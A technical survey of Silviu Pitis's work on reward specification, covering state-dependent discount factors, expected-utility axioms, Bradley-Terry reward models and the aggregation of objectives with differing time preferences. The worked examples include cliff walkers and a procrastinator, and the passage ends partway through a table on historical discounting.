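# Silviu Pitis on reward specification, preference modeling and aggregating objectives

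## Who Silviu Pitis is, and the ideas his work starts from

Silviu Pitis is a computer scientist who studies which goals and rewards to give artificial agents, and how to combine the aims of several people, or several purposes, into one. In *What do we want AI to optimize for?*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute profile from the autumn of 2024, he said that his main research question had never changed. The profile's title is the first half of that question, and the second half is "If we aggregate values from society, what weights do we use, and whose values?"

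Pitis has degrees in business from the Schulich School of Business and in law from Harvard. In the summer of 2015 he was swamped with repetitive administrative tasks at a New York firm, and he took a machine learning course to see whether he could automate some of them. He had always felt that computer programs lacked human intuition, and neural networks seemed to him to provide it. He moved to computer science, earned a master's degree at Georgia Tech and then began a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Jimmy Ba.

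According to the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, Pitis worked there after his doctorate with the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith, as a Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellow. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes the fellowships as part of a set of one-year, $100,000 project grants. McIlraith's project under the program is about deriving human-readable rules from sources such as training manuals and using them to limit the risks of semi-autonomous AI agents. The University of Michigan's *CSE welcomes six new faculty* lists Pitis as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering, starting in fall 2026.

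While still a doctoral student, Pitis won a $150,000 Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the program put $10 million into research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. It offered graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI said it worried that people cannot judge work far beyond their own ability, such as a million lines of very complicated code. Pitis proposed to study a problem that arises even with much easier material. Human supervisors often compare options whose descriptions are incomplete, and they fill the gaps with unstated assumptions. He wanted to know how this affects the decisions of an AI system that learns from these comparisons.

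In the 2024 interview Pitis also said that the aim is to align agents with "what humans are trying to align to", rather than with humans themselves. He described people as having some ideal in mind, though nobody quite knows what it is, and said "we see the human almost as a proxy to it". If that's right, a designer has no reason to copy people's mistakes into a machine. But nobody can observe the ideal directly, so somebody has to decide which parts of human behavior count as mistakes. Pitis usually does this with axioms, which are conditions that he thinks any sensible set of preferences should meet. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that as agents get stronger and their decisions more complex, "we should demand that the objectives of the model's internal systems be consistent". Philosophers and economists call this kind of work, about how an agent ought to choose, "normative", as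 opposed to "descriptive" work about how people do choose.

Pitis's thesis, *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making* (2025), has three themes, and in each he breaks something large into smaller parts.

- Axiomatic task specification. Pitis derives from basic axioms that an agent's way of discounting the future should be able to vary with its situation, and that an agent with several objectives may need rewards that depend on the past.
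- Causal task structures. Two arms of a robot affect each other when they touch and otherwise mostly don't. Pitis uses this sort of local independence to make new training data out of old, and an agent that learned only from recorded data could then solve a task it had never seen.
- Task space geometry. This covers how an agent should pick goals to practice on, so as to spread out the range of things it has managed to reach, and how to measure the distance between goals when getting from A to B may be harder than getting back.

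Only the axiomatic theme directly addresses whose values count and how much; the other two are mostly about learning efficiently once someone has set the goal. Pitis writes in the abstract that general purpose alignment is "a hard problem that may ultimately prove intractable", and he says only that task structure offers workable ways to make progress on it.

### Markov decision processes and the reward hypothesis

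Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Almost all of its theory models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) notes that Richard Bellman's classic 1957 MDP study arose from an equipment replacement problem, and a workshop machine still makes a good example.

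The state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which here is the condition of the machine. An action is something the agent can do, such as keeping the machine or replacing it. Transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, given the present state and the action. For example, a worn machine may break down if the owner keeps it another day. The reward is a number for each step, such as the day's earnings minus its costs. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.

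The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, the number by which value one step later is multiplied when the agent counts it now. The discounted return is the sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀ is the reward of the present step, R₁ that of the next step, and so on. The value of a policy is the return it yields on average, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, forever. The future looks the same from tomorrow as it does from today, so the value V must satisfy V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

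A γ below 1 keeps the infinite sum finite, and Pitis points out that the reasons for discounting at a fixed rate have historically been practical ones like this. But γ is also part of the objective, so changing it can change which choice is best. Suppose an old machine earns 1 a day forever, while replacing it costs 10 today and brings in 2 a day from tomorrow. At γ = 0.9, keeping the old machine is worth 10 and replacing it is worth −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8, so the owner should keep it. At γ = 0.99, keeping it is worth 100 and replacing it is worth −10 + 0.99 × 200 = 188, so the owner should replace it.

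In an MDP, "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The reward also depends only on these, and a reward of this kind is called Markovian. If the machine's risk of breaking down depends on when somebody last serviced it, the state has to include the service date as well as the machine's condition. Similarly, a robot that should bring exactly one cup of coffee each morning needs a reward that depends on whether it has already brought one. That reward is non-Markovian if the state covers only where the robot and the cup are, but Markovian if the state also records whether the coffee has arrived. Whether a process or reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described. A designer can usually restore the property by adding to the description, but the agent then has more states to learn about.

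Because of this restriction, every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that it applies the same rule at every step, regardless of how the agent reached its current state. So if the best behavior for some purpose requires remembering the past, no MDP on that set of states can have that purpose as its objective.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, associates the reward hypothesis with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and describes it as the idea that lets designers define an objective as a discounted sum of Markovian rewards. The hypothesis combines two claims, that a single number can express how good a possible future is, and that this number is a discounted sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. Someone could accept the first claim and reject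 the second. For example, most readers could give a novel a mark out of ten, but few would arrive at it by marking each page without regard to the pages before it and adding up the marks.

### Expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the standard argument for the single number in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing between gambles, which economists call lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms, as Pitis uses them, are four conditions on such choices.

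- Asymmetry: an agent that strictly prefers A to B does not also strictly prefer B to A.
- Negative transitivity: if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. Together with asymmetry this puts all the options in one ranking, with ties allowed.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. What might have happened on the other branch makes no difference.
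- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. Nothing is so bad that a tiny enough chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. To find the utility of an outcome in between, we find the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good. If that gamble has a 60% chance of the best outcome, the utility is 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, just as water's freezing point is 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, but after that choice the agent's preferences determine all the other utilities.

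In Pitis's papers, the outcomes are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and the policy followed from there, with all chance events still unresolved. The theorem therefore assigns one number to each prospect as a whole. Pitis needs further axioms about time to break that number into rewards for single steps.

Independence is the most criticized of the four conditions. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between a sure million and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many take the sure million first and the five-million gamble second. Independence rules out this pair of choices because the two cases differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share (a million in the first case,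 nothing in the second). Some people keep their answers after hearing this explanation, which makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as a mistake.

Pitis defends the axioms only briefly. In the 2019 paper he declines to argue for the classical axioms, apart from asymmetry. In the 2023 paper he grants that independence is disputed, but answers that the standard reinforcement learning model is more restrictive than his axioms. That is a fair reply to anyone who already works with MDPs, since they have already accepted independence, knowingly or not. It won't persuade someone who doubts expected utility altogether. The axioms also concern only the form of preferences, so an agent with cruel or pointless aims can satisfy all four. Consistency of this kind can therefore be at most one part of what people want from an AI system.

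### Reward models

In a game, the designer can use the score as the reward. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for "give a helpful answer", so developers of language models have to estimate one from people's judgments. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When OpenAI launched the grants, it named RLHF as its way of aligning the systems of that time.

It starts with comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another AI model, picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score r. What connects scores to choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. In the Bradley-Terry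 model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a 1-point lead gives it 73%, and a 2-point lead gives it 88%. During training, each comparison produces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chose A, the penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when A leads by 2 points. The training algorithm adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average penalty. Developers then use the trained network's score as the reward, and train the language model to write answers that score highly.

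The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change the result, so the comparisons alone don't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

The scores are also less like utilities than they look. A VNM utility reflects what risks an agent would take to get something, whereas a Bradley-Terry score reflects how reliably judges agree. Suppose 95 out of 100 judges prefer the version of an answer without a stray comma, and 60 out of 100 prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice. The formula gives a gap of about 2.9 points for the first pair and about 0.4 for the second. A language model that maximizes the average score then gains about seven times as much from removing the comma as from giving the safer advice, though hardly any of the judges would say the comma matters more.

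The formula also doesn't account for who the judges are. Each comparison normally counts the same in the average penalty, so a person who supplies a thousand comparisons has a hundred times the influence of a person who supplies ten. If nobody chooses the weights Pitis asks about, they depend on how many comparisons each person happened to supply.

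## The 2019 argument against a fixed discount factor

In the machine example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changed whether the owner should replace the old machine, so γ is part of what the owner wants. Economists usually treat it that way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Tjalling Koopmans derived a single discount factor between 0 and 1 from conditions on preferences in 1960, whereas reinforcement learning researchers often treat γ as a setting to tune. In 2019 Pitis also treated γ as part of an agent's preferences, but argued that rationality doesn't require it to be the same in every situation. An agent can count the next step at half its value in one situation and at nine tenths in another, and still be consistent.

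### What the preferences are about

Before axioms can be applied to an agent's preferences, it has to be clear what those preferences are over. One candidate is the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. Suppose two drivers get home unhurt at the same time, but one of them ran a red light. Someone judging only by what happened may rank the trips equal, but not someone who considers what could have happened. That second judgment also depends on how the driver would have reacted to a car in the junction, which the trajectory doesn't include. Pitis concludes that without further assumptions, preferences over trajectories fail even asymmetry, the first of the VNM axioms.

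Comparing policies alone has a different problem, because nobody can say which of two policies is better without knowing what state the agent starts in. The best way to drive on ice, for example, may be the worst way to drive on a dry road. Pitis's prospects avoid both problems because each one includes the starting state and the whole policy.

He also has to assume "Markov preference", which means that the agent's ranking of prospects doesn't depend on how it reached the present state. The coffee robot breaks this assumption if its state leaves out whether the coffee has arrived. Pitis shows that a designer can always satisfy the assumption by redefining the states, so that two histories count as the same state only if they end in the same original state and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. There may be infinitely many of these new states, even if the environment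 has only a few.

Expected utility theory also requires a ranking of prospects that start in different states, but an agent in the kitchen never chooses between a future that starts there and one that starts in the garden. Pitis borrows the "veil of ignorance" from John Harsanyi and John Rawls, imagining the agent choosing before it knows where it will start. He adds that an agent's designer is in a similar position, since the designer can set the agent's internal state to anything. This is probably the weakest step in the construction, and in 2023 Pitis dropped it when modeling agents that combine several objectives.

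### The seven axioms

The first four axioms are the VNM conditions (asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity), applied to gambles over prospects. Pitis adds three more.

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies would produce exactly the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there. What a policy would do in a place it never reaches doesn't count.
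- Dynamic consistency: an agent that is about to take action a prefers to follow policy Π afterwards, rather than Ω, if and only if it still prefers Π once it has taken a.
- Horizon continuity: suppose the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to some other policy. As n grows, the utility of doing this approaches the utility of following Π forever. The very distant future eventually stops mattering.

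The argument relies mostly on dynamic consistency, which is weaker than it may sound. It requires the agent's preferences to agree before and after the action, but not before and after chance settles where the action leads. A plan that the agent prefers overall can still be the worse one in some of the states the agent may reach.

In the 2023 paper, Pitis defines a prospect as the random process itself, so two policies that produce the same process are the same prospect. The paper has no separate axiom about unrealizable actions.

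### Deriving a discount that varies

For a fixed state s and action a, there are two ways to score a policy Π that the agent might follow after taking a. One is U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking a in s and then following Π. The other is E[U(s′, Π)], the utility of following Π from the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states.

Dynamic consistency implies that the two scores put all policies in the same order. Both are also expected-utility scales, so they agree about gambles between policies too. By the VNM theorem, two such scales for the same preferences can differ only in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit do, by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Hence

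U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where R is the added constant and Γ is the multiplier. This is Theorem 3 of the 2019 paper, a generalized form of the Bellman equation, the standard recursive formula for values in an MDP. R and Γ don't depend on Π, because s and a stayed fixed while only Π varied. But nothing in the proof makes the multiplier for one state and action equal to the multiplier for another. The usual MDP is the special case in which they all happen to be equal.

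For example, suppose there are two waiting rooms, and leaving either one at once is worth 10. In the first room, waiting one step before leaving is worth 15 and waiting two steps is worth 17.5. In the second room, the same waits are worth 19 and 27.1. By the formula, the gain from each further wait should be Γ times the previous gain. The gains are 5 and 2.5 in the first room, so Γ is 0.5. In the second they are 9 and 8.1, so Γ is 0.9. The reward for waiting is 10 in both rooms, but it cancels when we subtract one value from the next to get the gains, so no choice of rewards would let a single γ fit both rooms. The example also doesn't depend on the veil of ignorance, because waiting leaves the agent in the same room and we never compare the two rooms.

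A designer could reproduce these numbers with γ fixed at 0.9 by pretending that each wait in the first room has a 4 in 9 chance of ending the episode, with no reward afterwards. This would get the agent's preferences right by giving it a false belief about the world. It also can't make the next step count for more than γ, because a chance of ending can only reduce the weight on what follows.

### Discounts above 1

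The proof requires Γ to be positive and sets no upper limit. Horizon continuity does set one, but only for the long run. In Pitis's example, a walker tries to stay on a high path, which gives a reward of 25 per step with a Γ of 1.2. Half the time she trips and slides down to a lower path, where the best continuation is worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay up satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

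which gives 182.5. Each further step on the high path counts for 1.2 times as much as the last, but she gets there only half the time, so its weight in the average shrinks by a factor of 0.6. With several states, the same calculation uses a matrix of discounts multiplied by transition probabilities, and the powers of this matrix must shrink to zero.

Economists have a similar condition, which Stachurski and Zhang (2019) call "eventual discounting" in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*. They check a published model in which one state has a discount factor of 1.02 and the probability of remaining in that state is at most 0.82. Their product is below 0.84, so the model satisfies the condition.

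Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived nearly the same formula as Pitis but concluded that the discount can never exceed 1. They assumed that every conceivable trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If an action had a discount above 1, repeatedly adding it to the start of a trajectory would make the utilities grow without limit, contradicting their assumption.

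Pitis has two replies. The first is that his theory assigns utility to prospects, so individual trajectories need not have finite utility. The walker who never trips collects an unbounded total, but this has probability zero and the average is still 182.5. In the second, he grants that all possible trajectories have bounded utility, but points out that the argument also relies on impossible ones. A chess player can't keep repeating the same pawn move, so there is no reason to ask what doing so would be worth. The second reply is safer, since some decision theorists want bounded utilities for independent reasons, but it covers only actions that the agent can't keep repeating, such as a one-time investment, and so doesn't apply to the walker's steps.

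### The optimizing MDP

The main example in the 2019 paper, the Cliff Example, has the same walker without the tripping. She walks on one of three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on one path forever is worth 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Jumping from the middle path to the low one at once is worth 80, and going from the high path to the low one as fast as possible is worth 70. Waiting a step first lowers these values to 70 and 60. All of these values fit the axioms. For instance, a reward of 25 and a Γ of 0.5 for staying on the high path give 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

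No MDP with a fixed γ on these three states has all of these values, but Pitis proves that one always exists that gets the best policy right. Choose any γ below 1 and set

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[U\*(s′)]

where U\*(s, a) is the utility of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and U\*(s′) is the utility of acting optimally from the next state. In this "optimizing MDP", the best policy is the same as before and its value equals its true utility in every state. The rewards absorb the error in the discount, but they are calculated for an agent that goes on to act optimally, and they can be badly wrong for one that doesn't.

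At γ = 0.9, the reward for staying high is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 and the reward for staying in the middle is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Over an infinite walk, the discounted rewards sum to −30 and −20. The true utilities are 50 and 0, so the MDP ranks the two paths in the wrong order. Changing γ doesn't help, because the middle path's total is always exactly 10 higher.

A perfect walker goes straight to the low path, so the error never affects her. But suppose she starts on the high path and hasn't learned that she can jump from the middle to the low one. She can stay where she is, which is worth 50, or step down and stay in the middle, which is worth −2 with the rewards and discounts in the paper's supplement. The optimizing MDP gives these options values of −30 and −20, so she steps down and loses 52 units of utility.

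Pitis thinks real agents may all be in her position, because the preferences a general-purpose agent should serve could be too complex for any agent, human or artificial, to satisfy perfectly. He proves that the shortfall in true utility is a linear function of the shortfall in the MDP. But the function needn't be increasing, so a policy that scores better in the MDP can have lower true utility. The theorem also makes it harder to infer preferences from behavior, because optimal behavior fits every fixed γ equally well. An observer would need to know how the agent ranks its worse options.

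It's unclear how often such reversals would matter in practice. Pitis made up the utilities to illustrate them, and the paper has no experiments. He also admits there is no obvious way to get people to express preferences over prospects, since they'd have to compare whole policies without knowing how any chance event will turn out. Asking for Γ directly would also be hard, because its value depends on the length of a time step and small errors matter a lot. For example, raising a fixed γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%. Pitis suggests asking instead how much weight each state gets in total over the long run.

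### Histories instead of prospects

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from something that is easier to show to people, a finite history of observations and actions. Their goals don't mention the environment, which only determines which histories can occur. They add a single axiom to the VNM four, called temporal γ-indifference. Take two gambles over histories, and put the same first step t in front of both. The preference between them must then be γ(t) times as strong as it was before. (Strength means something here because an agent can trade one difference against another in a gamble.) They prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when

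u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front. This is the formula Pitis found, with histories in place of prospects.

Here the discount lies between 0 and 1 only because the axiom stipulates it. Bowling and colleagues show that without this limit, their axiom is equivalent to a "memorylessness" condition from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). The condition requires that past events never change the ranking of what may come next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already used it to derive a reward and a positive multiplier with no upper bound. Three different sets of axioms thus lead to a discount that can vary, and capping it at 1 requires an extra assumption.

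Pitis cites both of these papers and objects to starting from trajectories. He argues that people often consider what could have happened, so it's unclear why their preferences over trajectories should satisfy asymmetry or independence. Bowling and colleagues could answer that running the red light is an action and therefore part of the driver's history, but how dangerous it was depends on the traffic, and they deliberately keep the environment out of the goal. Prospects do include the environment, so preferences over them don't carry over to a new one.

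The objection shows that the axioms are less obvious for histories than they look. It matters less for designing an agent, since Pitis himself uses his formula to assign a discounted value to every trajectory, and an agent of either kind would run much the same calculation. Bowling and colleagues also need a rule for comparing policies by the histories they produce. Under their rule, one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its histories are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view but "just one choice", even though Abel is a coauthor of the 2023 paper.

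Some simple goals fit neither approach. Suppose an agent should take opposite actions in two states but may take either action in the first. The right action in the second state then depends on what the agent did in the first, which violates both temporal γ-indifference and Pitis's Markov preference.

### Variable discounting in 2026

Recent work has mostly adopted the variable discount without the argument about rationality. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Pitis but varies the discount to make learning more reliable. A small neural network sets a discount between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state, so that the agent relies less on its estimates of the future where they are poor. The obvious ways to train this network fail because it can reduce its measured error just by lowering the discount. One of them drove the average discount down to 0.9000 in all three test environments.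 *AdaGamma* instead trains the network to match returns over several steps, calculated with a separate reference discount. On a simulated walking robot, this raised a standard algorithm's average reward from about 5,371 to 6,908. The method also beat the fixed-discount version in a four-week live test at JD Logistics. These results are good evidence that a variable discount can help an agent learn, but not that anyone's preferences have one, since both versions were trying to do well on the same task.

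Other researchers let the discount depend on time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, study hyperbolic discounting, among other forms. In their example, the factor for one more step of delay starts at 1/2 and rises to 10/11 nine steps later. People with such preferences may take $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow, but prefer the $1.10 if both payments are pushed back a year. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, trace the problem with this to the economist Robert Strotz, who showed that a plan that is best today may no longer look best tomorrow, even without new information. A Γ that depends only on the state and action doesn't have this problem, because dynamic consistency is built into it. Moghimi and colleagues deal with it by evaluating everything from the starting point and letting the policy depend on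 time. They also assume that a later reward never counts for more than an earlier one, which rules out factors above 1.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, returns to those factors and considers agents that choose better actions more often but give every action some chance. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. The best policy is always to take the safe action, which is worth 20. But an agent that chooses too randomly keeps taking the risky action, and below a certain level of precision the equation for its value has no finite solution. Pitis's remedy is horizon continuity, an axiom that (under a technical condition) guarantees a solution at every level of precision. It excludes examples like this one, because the distant future never stops mattering to an agent that always takes the risky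 action. A designer who estimates Γ from data would therefore have to check that the estimates satisfy the axiom.

### Many goals instead of one reward

The 2019 paper's second solution is to give up on a single MDP for everything. The agent would first pick a goal and then work on an MDP made for that goal, with its own rewards and perhaps its own γ. Pitis expects people to be better at ranking goals than at ranking detailed courses of action, so there should be fewer reversals. The approach still needs a way to choose between goals, which he doesn't supply. But the goals all share one world, so what an agent learns about it while pursuing one goal can help with the others. Much of his later work uses this.

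In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Pitis, Chan and colleagues asked which goals an agent should practice while the ones it will be tested on are still out of reach. Their agent picks goals that it has reached before but only rarely, which keeps it practicing near the limit of what it can do. On long tasks such as navigating mazes and stacking blocks, it needed about a tenth as much experience as the best earlier methods. An agent with many goals also needs to know how far apart they are. In *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020), Pitis, Chan and colleagues designed neural networks whose distances always obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but can differ depending on the direction of travel. These networks predicted distances in graphs better than earlier networks that obeyed the inequality.

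*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, the method used to create the recombined training data in Pitis's thesis. For example, CoDA can combine the movement of a two-armed robot's left arm at one recorded moment with the movement of its right arm at another, provided that the arms touch in neither. Agents trained with these added examples did significantly better on tasks whose parts rarely interact. MoCoDA, which Pitis, Creager and colleagues published in 2022, adds a learned model of how each part moves, so it can also generate examples from unrecorded combinations of positions. An agent trained on these examples solved a robot manipulation task on which standard methods of learning from recorded data failed.

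## Why combining objectives with different time preferences needs memory

A household robot that serves a couple has to weigh their goals against each other, and one of them may be much more patient than the other. In his 2023 paper, Pitis proved that when their patience differs, the robot can't combine their wishes consistently using a reward that depends only on the current state and action, even if a reward of that kind describes each person's wishes perfectly.

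His motivating example has one person with two aims, work and play. Every day she does one or the other, and her situation never changes, so there is only one state. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because she cares much less about playing in the future than about playing now. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. She values a plan by adding up the two discounted sums:

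- always play: 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00
- always work: 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00
- play once, then always work: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20
- play twice, then always work: 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18

Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow 0.27. So the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the next day she faces the same choice with the same numbers, so she plays again. If she replans every day, she plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

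Her best plan requires one action on the first day and a different one on every later day. No MDP on this single state has that plan as its only optimal policy, because every MDP has a stationary optimal policy.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Pitis argues that she was right to add the two sums, because addition follows from conditions that most people would accept.

- The individual preferences and the combined preference all satisfy the VNM axioms.
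- They all satisfy dynamic consistency, which the procrastinator violates.
- Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
- Unrestricted domain: the method of combining works for any individual preferences that satisfy the axioms, including preferences that conflict.
- Sensitivity: each individual's preferences can make a difference to the result.

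Pareto indifference is weaker than the usual requirement that the group prefer whatever all its members prefer. Pitis chose it so that the combined preference can go against a deviant one, such as a sociopath's, when everyone else is indifferent.

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference together make the combined value a weighted sum,

V_Σ = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the individual values and c is a constant. Pareto indifference means that the combined value can depend only on the individual values. An even gamble between two prospects gives each individual the average of the two values, and it must also give the combined preference the average of its two values. A weighted sum plus a constant is the only kind of function that fits all such gambles. The weights are the same in every state and for every policy, but the theorem doesn't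 say what they should be. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so somebody still has to judge how a gain for Alice compares with a gain for Bob.

### The impossibility proof

Suppose that a robot serves Alice and Bob, and fix a state s and an action a. The robot could follow one of three policies after taking a, and Alice and Bob rank them in opposite orders. The proof works for general values, but these will do as an illustration:

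| Value after the action | Π | Λ | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bob | −1 | 0 | 3 |

An even gamble between Π and Ω is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, so Alice is indifferent between this gamble and Λ, while Bob prefers the gamble. We can calculate in two ways how much better it is, under the combined preference before action a, to follow a with the gamble than with Λ.

One way is to apply Harsanyi's theorem before discounting. The combined gain is then w₁ times Alice's gain plus w₂ times Bob's. Under the generalized Bellman formula from the 2019 paper, the value before the action of a gain that comes after it is γ₁ times that gain for Alice and γ₂ times that gain for Bob. The rewards cancel because the action is the same. The result is w₁γ₁ × 0 + w₂γ₂ × 1 = w₂γ₂.

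The other way is to discount before applying Harsanyi's theorem. The combined preference is dynamically consistent, so it has its own discount γΣ, and the gain is γΣ × (w₁ × 0 + w₂ × 1) = w₂γΣ. Both calculations measure the same thing, so

w₂γ₂ = w₂γΣ

A gamble with a 75% chance of Π and a 25% chance of Ω is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and the same steps give

w₁γ₁ = w₁γΣ

Sensitivity requires both weights to be nonzero, so γ₁ = γΣ = γ₂. But unrestricted domain allows Alice and Bob to have different discounts, so no combined preference can meet all the conditions. If their discounts are equal in every situation, the robot can maximize a weighted sum of their rewards.

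Economists had already found similar conflicts in groups that choose a common stream of consumption. Stéphane Zuber showed in 2011 that a planner who respects unanimity and ignores the past can rank plans the same way at every date only if everyone discounts at the same constant rate. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv later proved that if people differ at all in patience, every Pareto efficient rule other than a dictatorship is inconsistent over time. Pitis cites Zuber's result as one of the closest to his own. He extends the problem to MDPs and adds a rule that lets an agent avoid it.

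### One stored number per objective

The proof uses the same weights before and after the action. That is justified only if the agent can compare prospects that start in different states without regard to how it got there, which in 2019 required the veil of ignorance. If we give up these comparisons, the weights can depend on history. Writing w′ for the weights after the action, the two equations become

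w₁γ₁ = w₁′γΣ and w₂γ₂ = w₂′γΣ

and they now have a solution for any pair of discounts. After every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount. (It also divides all the weights by γΣ, which leaves their ratio unchanged.)

This stops the procrastinator from putting off work again. Her weights for play and work both start at 1, and after a day of play they fall to 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so she works as planned.

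The reward is still a single number, and it becomes Markovian again once the state includes the weights. If γΣ is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day. Play then has a reward of 0.50 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while work always has 0.30. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that can see the weights would play once and then work. The theorem is therefore compatible with scalar rewards. It means that a state description can be sufficient for each objective separately but omit information needed to combine them.

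The enlarged state needs only one extra number per objective, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With fixed discounts, a step counter is enough, because the weights depend only on how many steps have passed. The agent has to keep track of what happened only if the discounts vary with the state and action.

### The first decision maker rules forever

After ten days, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3% of its starting value. A robot that serves an impatient Alice and a patient Bob would likewise end up working almost entirely for Bob. On the first day Alice has no reason to object, because she hardly cares about days that far off. But when the tenth day comes, she cares about it as much as she once cared about the first. If the robot is dynamically consistent, her later preferences have no effect on what it does. The problem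 is worse for a system that outlives the people who set it up, and Pitis writes that "our current generation should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors".

Giving every generation some weight doesn't solve this. If utilities are bounded and there are infinitely many generations, the weights must shrink so fast that a finite number of early generations determine the outcome. Choosing the single unchanging policy that is best on average over all days doesn't solve it either. For the procrastinator, that policy is to always work, which has a value of 3.00, but playing on the first day would raise the first planner's value to 3.20 without hurting anyone later. Economists have shown that no rule can treat all generations equally and also accept every improvement that harms nobody.

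Pitis proposes a compromise that he calls historical discounting, in which the agent gradually forgets old preferences. After each step,

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γΣ) + (1 − η) × (starting weight for the present generation)

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the first day's preferences rule forever, and at η = 0 every day starts afresh. He tries this on a procrastinator whose tastes change. Over the first ten days, her liking for ordinary play gives way to a liking for occasional play, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and is rewarding only after a long enough break.

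| η | Best behavior | Value to the first day's planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.90 | play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |

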